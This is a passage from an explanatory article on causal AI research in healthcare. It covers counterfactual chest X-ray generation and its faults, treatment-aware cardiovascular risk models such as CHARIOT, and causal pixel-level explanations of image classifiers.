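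Glocker's group mostly avoids the problem by choosing the causal variables in advance. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded attributes and a hand-drawn graph to build a deep structural causal model, meaning a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. The paper predates the Hub's grant, and much of the Hub's work on images builds on it. For chest X-rays, the attributes were age, sex, race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Age could affect the disease, and all four could affect the image. The model treated everything else about the image, such as rib shape and posture, as noise.

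To make a counterfactual scan, the model follows the three steps for any counterfactual:

1. An encoder compresses the scan into a code, given the patient's actual attributes. From the code and the attributes, a decoder predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each pixel x. The model stores what is left over, ε = (x − μ)/σ.
2. The user changes an attribute. The model updates whatever depends on it, so a change of age may also change the disease.
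3. The decoder predicts a new mean and spread from the same code and the new attributes, and adds back the same leftover noise.

If a pixel has a brightness of 130 where the decoder expected 120 with a spread of 5, then ε is 2. If the expected brightness without fluid is 90 with the same spread, the counterfactual pixel is 90 + 2 × 5 = 100. Keeping the code and each pixel's ε makes the new image look like the same patient.

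### When one change exaggerates another

The decoder can ignore the new attribute, because the code may already contain the old one. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a second round of training. Separate networks predicted each attribute from the counterfactual images, and the researchers adjusted the image model until the predictions matched the intended attributes. The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). The figures for real scans come from the same group's later paper, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025).

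| Attribute recognised | Attribute changed | Before extra training | After extra training | Real scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | 0.584 | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| Disease | Disease | 0.724 | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Disease | Sex | 0.931 | 0.969 | 0.944 |
| Race | Disease | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.953 |

The extra training made the changes visible. But it also made disease easier to recognise than it is in real patients, even when the user had changed only the patient's sex. This fault is called attribute amplification, where changing one attribute exaggerates others that should have stayed the same. The training encourages it because the score keeps improving until the recognition network predicts every attribute with full confidence. An image of a real patient with a little fluid should get a less confident prediction, so an image with more obvious fluid scores better. The last row shows the opposite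 fault, since signs of race faded when the user changed the disease.

The CHAI Hub's publication list includes two remedies for attribute amplification. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to the yes-or-no labels used in the extra training and replaced them with graded ones, which can express uncertainty. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, which Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, deals with diffusion models. These models have a setting that strengthens the influence of the requested attributes, but using the same strength for every attribute also exaggerates the ones the user did not change. The factored version uses one strength for the attributes the user changes and another for the rest. Both remedies address labelled attributes, so a pacemaker that nobody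 recorded could still fade or disappear.

### What the optimal transport result proves

Even a model without amplification might produce the wrong counterfactual, because models that fit the same data can give different counterfactuals, as in the drug example. The 2025 paper on optimal transport gives conditions under which only one counterfactual is possible.

A counterfactual is simple to calculate for a single number, such as brain volume. Suppose a 60-year-old's brain volume is at the 30th percentile for that age, and a higher noise term always means a larger brain. Then at 70 the same person would be at the 30th percentile for 70-year-olds, and data on the two age groups are enough to calculate the volume.

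An image has thousands of pixels, so it can't be ranked by percentile as a single number can. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport instead. They choose the map from random noise to the distribution of scans for given attributes that moves the points least, measured by average squared distance. The mathematician Yann Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is only one such map. Running it backwards on a patient's scan with the patient's actual attributes recovers the noise, and running it forwards from that noise with new attributes gives the counterfactual scan.

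The main result requires the noise to be independent of the attributes. This excludes hidden confounders, although the researchers extend the result to some cases where other variables compensate for them. The noise must also have as many dimensions as the image, and the distributions must have no gaps. The strongest assumption is that anatomy and scanner turn noise into scans by the least-movement map, which no number of ordinary scans can confirm. The theorem gives a single answer under these assumptions, but that answer may be wrong if any of them is false.

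The paper also states that the map from actual to counterfactual scans preserves patients' relative order, in a sense that extends to many dimensions, and suggests that this matters for fairness. The claim about order is wrong as stated. Suppose two noise terms, u and v, produce two measurements: u + 2v and 2u + 5v with the actual attributes, and u − 2v and −2u + 5v with the new ones. Both are least-movement maps. If two patients differ only by 0.5 in u, their actual measurements differ by 0.5 and 1, and their counterfactual measurements by 0.5 and −1. The paper's condition requires 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) to be positive, but it is −0.75. The counterfactual is still unique, but the patients' relative order can change.

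The method did well where the researchers knew the true answer. Given single points on ellipses, it estimated where each point would have been at every other angle with an average error of 0.76%, against 607% for an earlier method in the same setting. A similar model without optimal transport had an error of 2.3%, so most of that improvement did not depend on the theorem. On chest X-rays, changing the disease moved the AUC for race by 0.6 points from its value on real scans, compared with 16 points for the 2023 model. The result for age was slightly worse.

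### Using counterfactual scans

Some uses of counterfactual images do not require them to be accurate for the individual patient. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses them as training data. In contrastive learning, a network learns to describe two versions of an image in the same way. The second version is usually a cropped or recoloured copy. This paper instead generates a version that looks as if it came from a different scanner, so that the network will learn to ignore the scanner. On chest X-rays and mammograms, this worked better across scanners than ordinary contrastive learning, especially for scanners that were rare in the training data.

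This is probably the most convincing use so far, because success means classifying real scans more accurately, which anyone with labelled data can measure. If the generated images were poor, the classifier would not improve.

The CHAI Hub's stress-testing project, which involves Edinburgh, Imperial, King's and Canon Medical Systems, would use counterfactuals to test medical AI. A tester could, for example, change only the patient's sex in an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. This would help where a hospital has few patients of a particular kind. The project also plans to simulate real-world changes and discuss the results with regulators.

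But the test is only as reliable as the image generator. A weak classifier may pass if changing the sex also makes the fluid more obvious, as it did with the 2023 model, and a good classifier may fail if the generator blurs the fluid. Before a regulator relies on such a test, somebody should confirm its results on real patients from at least some of the groups concerned.

### Checking an image that has no original

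Nobody can photograph what would have happened, so there is no true scan to compare a counterfactual with. Researchers measure three properties instead:

- **Composition:** if the user changes nothing, the model should return the original scan.
- **Effectiveness:** if the user changes an attribute, the new value should be recognisable in the image.
- **Reversibility:** if the user makes a change and then undoes it, the original scan should come back.

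These checks are useful because a model that fails one has a fault, but passing them proves much less. A program that added the same patch of fluid to every healthy lung and removed it again on request could pass all three without revealing anything about how the disease would look in a particular patient. Measuring effectiveness can also be circular. In the 2023 study, the networks that measured it had also guided the image model's extra training, so the model had in effect been trained to do well on the test. The 2025 paper warns that these measures are not evidence of causal validity.

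Researchers could better check some counterfactual images by comparing them with real scans. To test a change of scanner, they could scan the same volunteers on two machines and compare the second scan with the model's counterfactual. Scans from before and after an illness would be a rougher guide, since other things change in between. Researchers can't make this kind of comparison for changes of race or sex.

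*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) warns against "causal-washing", in which methods adopt causal terminology without the evidence that causal claims require. Typical signs are unstated assumptions and causal claims that rest only on accurate predictions. The article concerns a different family of models and its warning is not aimed at the Hub, but it applies to any group that puts "causal" in its titles.

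They propose three levels of evidence. Causally inspired methods use causal ideas, but their developers make no causal claims about what the methods learn. Causally structured methods learn a graph or estimate an effect, and their results agree with existing knowledge. Causally validated methods are used to claim new discoveries, which need a plausible mechanism, experiments or prospective studies, replication in at least two independent groups of patients, and an analysis of how much hidden confounding would overturn the result.

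By this standard, counterfactual contrastive learning is causally inspired, which is enough for it to be useful. DOTS and the deep structural causal models are meant for the middle level, although DOTS still gets too many arrows wrong to be reliable there. None of these methods has the experimental support needed for the highest level. The optimal transport paper states its assumptions and what its image tests cannot establish, so it is not causal-washing. A hospital or regulator should expect the same disclosures from anyone who offers a counterfactual scan as evidence about a patient.

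## Predicting treatment outcomes and explaining classifications

### When a low risk is misleading

A clinical risk model usually estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of outcome Y for a patient with characteristics x who receives the care such patients received in the past. A doctor choosing a treatment needs P(Y | do(A = a), X = x), the probability of Y if this patient receives treatment a. Statisticians call an estimate of this second probability a prediction under intervention.

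Suppose that 12% of a certain group of patients would have a heart attack within ten years without treatment, and that a drug halves this risk to 6%. In the records used to build a model, doctors had treated 60% of the group, regardless of individual risk. A model that ignores treatment then reports a mixture of the two risks:

0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 6% = 8.4%

If doctors treat only people whose risk is at least 10%, a new patient from this group will not get the drug, even though their risk without it is 12%.

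The 8.4% figure is accurate for past patients but becomes wrong once doctors act on it, because patients like these then go untreated and 12% of them have heart attacks. A model retrained on their records would predict 12% and recommend the drug for all such patients. The next model, trained on those treated patients, would predict 6% and recommend it for none. The error matters less when treatment is rare. If doctors had treated only 10% of the original group, the model would have predicted 11.4% and correctly recommended the drug.

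Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, warn about this problem in QRISK3, which British GPs use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins people started after their risk assessment, so someone may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had the same flaw.

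Including treatment as an input would solve the problem in the example, where doctors treated patients regardless of risk, but in practice doctors tend to treat the patients they are most worried about. The PREDICT model, built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years, compared with 8% if she were not taking the drugs. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking them. The likely confounder is earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.

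Building the model only from untreated patients does not help, because those patients are the same unrepresentative group. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet 11 were mainly meant to help doctors decide who should receive it.

Extra inputs can also do harm. In a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, smoking appeared to be protective. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had equally healthy lungs, which hid some of the damage from smoking. According to van Geloven and colleagues, this finding almost led French policymakers to exclude smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

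### What the alternative requires

Users can treat a model's output as a prediction under intervention only if they can assume that its inputs account for all confounding, that no input is a consequence of the treatment, and that the way people entered the dataset does not create a false link between treatment and outcome. Randomised trials deal with confounding, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

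Researchers therefore often combine the two kinds of data, building a risk model from routine records and fixing the treatment effect at a value from trials. This assumes that the drug works equally well in both populations. It also assumes that the effect applies among people with the same values of the model's inputs.

Suppose half of a trial's patients have a 10% risk of illness and half have a 90% risk, and a drug cuts everyone's odds of illness by three quarters. The risks fall to 2.7% and 69.2%, so the average risk falls from 50% to 36%, which cuts the corresponding odds by only 44%. If developers use that 44% in a model that can tell the two groups apart, it will give low-risk patients a treated risk of 5.9% instead of the correct 2.7%. Hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events occur, have the same problem. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A flexible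 approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that many of the effects they use may be biased in this way.

### CHARIOT and the patient who comes back

Their methods underlie CHARIOT, a tool meant to show people how treatments and lifestyle changes would alter their cardiovascular risk. In England, people aged 40 to 74 can have an NHS Health Check, and those with a ten-year risk of at least 10% discuss with their GP how to reduce it. Existing calculators cannot work out how much losing weight, for example, would help, according to the study plan on the website of CPRD, which supplies anonymised GP records to researchers.

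The plan covered adults registered with GPs between 2005 and 2021, and the outcome was a first diagnosis of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). The team intended to estimate the effects of medicines from the records and to take most lifestyle effects from other sources, such as trials. Pate, Jiang and colleagues posted a paper on the tool's development and internal validation in September 2025. According to the University of Manchester's *CHARIOT* page, the project ran from July 2023 to December 2024 with charity funding, so it started before the Hub's grant and was not originally a Hub project.

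Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge the grant in their methods paper. They used the records of 4 million people, half to build their models and half to test them. Their results illustrate the approach and are separate from CHARIOT's.

Jane, an imaginary patient, is 65 and has type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a body mass index of 30. An ordinary model estimates her ten-year risk at 17.68% with blood pressure drugs and 15.32% without, the same reversal as in PREDICT. When the drug effect is fixed at a value from trials, her estimated risk is 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without.

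Jane takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model now estimates her risk at 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without. It counts part of the drugs' benefit twice, once through the fixed drug effect and again through her lower blood pressure. The 14.96% estimate is also based on her blood pressure staying at 120 if she stopped taking them. One solution is to keep using her reading from before treatment, so that neither estimate changes. That works for one or two drugs, but becomes unmanageable when many treatments affect several measurements.

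For those cases, Sperrin and colleagues combine an ordinary predictive model, which sets Jane's risk at her first visit, with a causal one that adjusts it for later changes. The adjustment is

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)^HR

where HR is the hazard ratio for the change. Each extra unit of blood pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025, so a fall of 20 units gives an HR of 1/1.025²⁰, or about 0.61. Jane's risk falls from 16.88% to 1 − 0.8312^0.61, which is 10.7%.

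The same calculation can be used to check the other results, and two of them do not match the effects listed in the paper.

| Change | Reported risk | Risk calculated from the listed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs, reaching 120 | 10.74% | 10.7% |
| Statins | 12.64% | 14.2% |
| Diet, lowering body mass index by 5 | 15.20% | 12.8% |
| All three risk factors at healthy levels | 6.22% | 6.2% |

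The statin result is consistent only with a 2.62-unit fall in blood pressure, but the paper lists a rise of that size. The diet result seems to leave out most of the accompanying falls in cholesterol and blood pressure. If the listed rise is a misprint, statins and dieting would help Jane about equally, but the reported figures make statins look much better. Neither discrepancy counts against the method, but both could easily mislead a patient choosing between the treatments.

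The method assumes that a given fall in blood pressure has the same effect whether someone achieves it by taking a pill or by exercising. It also treats every change since the first visit as the result of an intervention, although blood pressure and weight often drift with age. The causal graph linking weight, cholesterol, blood pressure and disease must also be correct.

### What internal validation cannot show

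In the test data, the combined model's predictions differed from the outcomes by an average of 0.1 percentage points. A version that used fixed causal effects for the three risk factors throughout was off by 0.5 points. The median age was about 35, and most people that young have a very low risk, so small average errors are weak evidence of accuracy for someone like Jane. Cholesterol readings were also missing for 83% of people, so the researchers filled them in statistically.

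The more serious limitation is that patients' records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. Sperrin and colleagues therefore calculated those outcomes using the same drug effects they had built into the models. If a drug works only half as well as they assumed, the prediction and the outcome used to check it will contain the same error. When they tried different effects in the test data, accuracy across the whole population barely changed. That is reassuring about the population averages, but it also means that a good score cannot show which treatment effect is right.

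The researchers also tried a check that does not depend on the assumed effects. It uses each person's data only for as long as they keep to one treatment plan, and gives extra weight to those who resemble the people dropped. The model seemed miscalibrated on this check. But a few people received most of the weight, and when the researchers used the same method to estimate the treatment effects, some estimates were in the wrong direction. The check was therefore probably confounded, and it neither confirmed nor refuted the model.

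Another clinical paper on the CHAI Hub's publication list, by Leighton, Leong and colleagues (2026), concerns weight gain caused by antipsychotic drugs. It combines a causal mediation analysis with a feasibility study of an "actionable" prediction model for obesity. Mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect into the part that works through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. This could help doctors choose what to target, but it needs stronger assumptions than estimating the total effect. Even a randomised trial does not randomise the intermediate variable, so that variable can share unmeasured causes with the outcome. A feasibility study can show whether researchers can build such a model, but doctors would also need to know whether using it reduces patients' weight gain.

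### Testing the tool as a treatment

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* for applying that standard to medical AI in general. They say developers should start from the clinical outcome they want to improve and work backwards, because good scores on old records may not lead to better outcomes. An AI tool helps patients only if it improves what someone does, so its effect is a causal question even if the model inside it is purely predictive.

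Van Geloven and colleagues propose a cluster-randomised trial, in which some hospitals use the tool, others continue as before, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Randomising whole hospitals makes sense because a doctor who has learned from the tool may treat every patient differently. Such a trial would show whether the tool helps, but not whether Jane's 10.74% is correct, because patients might benefit simply from having a longer conversation with their doctor when the tool is used.

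An accurate tool might also change very little. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention*, a review, reports signs that assessing people's overall cardiovascular risk has no effect on heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with standard care, though it may slightly improve blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking in high-risk groups. Two of CHARIOT's developers, Sophie Griffiths and Brian McMillan, write with colleagues in Policy@Manchester's *Healthy Hearts* that telling people their risk is often not enough to change their behaviour. They think the main obstacle is often that people lack the skills to act on good intentions. They think it helps to show people how much a particular change would lower their risk, as CHARIOT is designed to do, but they would combine this with structured support.

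There is no sign yet that any Hub tool has reached this stage. In January 2026, the CHAI Hub's *News* page described workshops on validating models and on evidence for regulators, but no prospective test or clinical use of a tool. There is also no known published report of CHARIOT being used in patient care, although its full title describes it as "embedded within the patient-facing health record". *Optimizing Cardiovascular Risk Management in Primary Care Using a Personalized eCoach Solution*, which is not on the Hub's publication list, is a study protocol for a digital coach that uses a similar model. That model is based on data from a cohort of about 9,000 people in the Netherlands.

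### Finding the pixels that matter

"What if" questions are much easier to answer in the Chockler group's work on explaining classifiers, because anyone can alter an image and rerun the classifier as often as they like.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give its original answer when everything else is masked. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so their tool, ReX, approximates the answer without access to the classifier's internal workings:

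1. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in every combination and records which versions keep the original classification.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score, divides the important rectangles into four again and repeats the process until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. If the classifier needs two rectangles together, ReX leaves one visible while it divides the other.
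3. It starts again from other random divisions, for example 20 times, and averages the scores.
4. It adds pixels to a masked image, starting with the highest score, until the classifier gives its original answer.

The algorithm defines a region's responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other regions that ReX must mask before the region becomes decisive. A region is decisive if masking it too would change the classification. Suppose a classifier recognises a bus if it can see either the front or the rear wheel. Masking the rear wheel alone doesn't change the classification, but masking it after the front wheel does, so k is 1 and the rear wheel's responsibility is 1/2. If the classifier needed both wheels, masking either one would change the classification, so k would be 0 and each wheel's responsibility would be 1.

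The paper's formal definition instead scores a region as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, which reverses both results.

| What the classifier needs | 1/(1 + k) | 1/(size of smallest sufficient set) |
|---|---|---|
| Either wheel | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Both wheels | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The choice affects the ranking, and therefore the size of the final explanation, but not whether the explanation is sufficient, because the last step tests sufficiency directly on the classifier.

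One example in the paper is a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. The rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to reach its label, but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. Across the experiments, explanations averaged 3% to 5% of the image, smaller than those from any other tool that treats the classifier as a black box. The test images were everyday photographs, but the group has since applied the approach to brain scans and spectroscopy.

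A small explanation is easier to inspect, but it may not be the only one, because an image can contain several sufficient regions. Masking also produces images unlike those in the training data, so a classifier may behave differently on a scan that is 95% blank than on a whole one.

### The classifier's reasons and the patient's disease

If a network has learned that X-rays with a certain hospital's label usually show pneumonia, ReX should highlight the label, even though it has nothing to do with what causes the disease. This would correctly explain the classification and show why it shouldn't be trusted. Even when ReX highlights a shadow on the lung, it is highlighting an effect of pneumonia, not its cause. The method is therefore better suited to exposing shortcuts, such as relying on the label, than to deciding on treatment.

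A tumour-free classification is harder to explain because the absence of a tumour has no location. If the classifier also calls a completely masked scan tumour-free, it needs no pixels to reach that answer, so the explanation is empty under the definition used by Chockler and colleagues. This is logically correct but useless to a radiologist who wants to know whether the network took account of a suspicious patch. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) addresses such cases. A radiologist would probably learn more from seeing what would have to change in the scan for the network to report a tumour, but that would not confirm that the patient is healthy.

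In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a 2026 workshop paper, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan build medical knowledge into the model instead of explaining the model afterwards. A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that people can name, such as fluid around the lungs, and then bases its diagnosis on them. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes, which is much harder when the explanation is a patch of pixels. The causal knowledge could also stop the model from treating two findings as independent evidence when one causes the other.

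This makes the model's reasoning easier to challenge, but only if its concepts mean what their names suggest. A network might score "fluid" partly from the hospital's label, and the medical term would then hide the shortcut. ReX could in principle be used to look for such shortcuts, but Chockler and colleagues caution that its results may be inaccurate for concept bottleneck models, because the method assumes that its inputs do not affect one another. A hospital considering such a model should therefore check how well the model's scores for each concept agree with radiologists' readings, as well as how often the final diagnosis is right.
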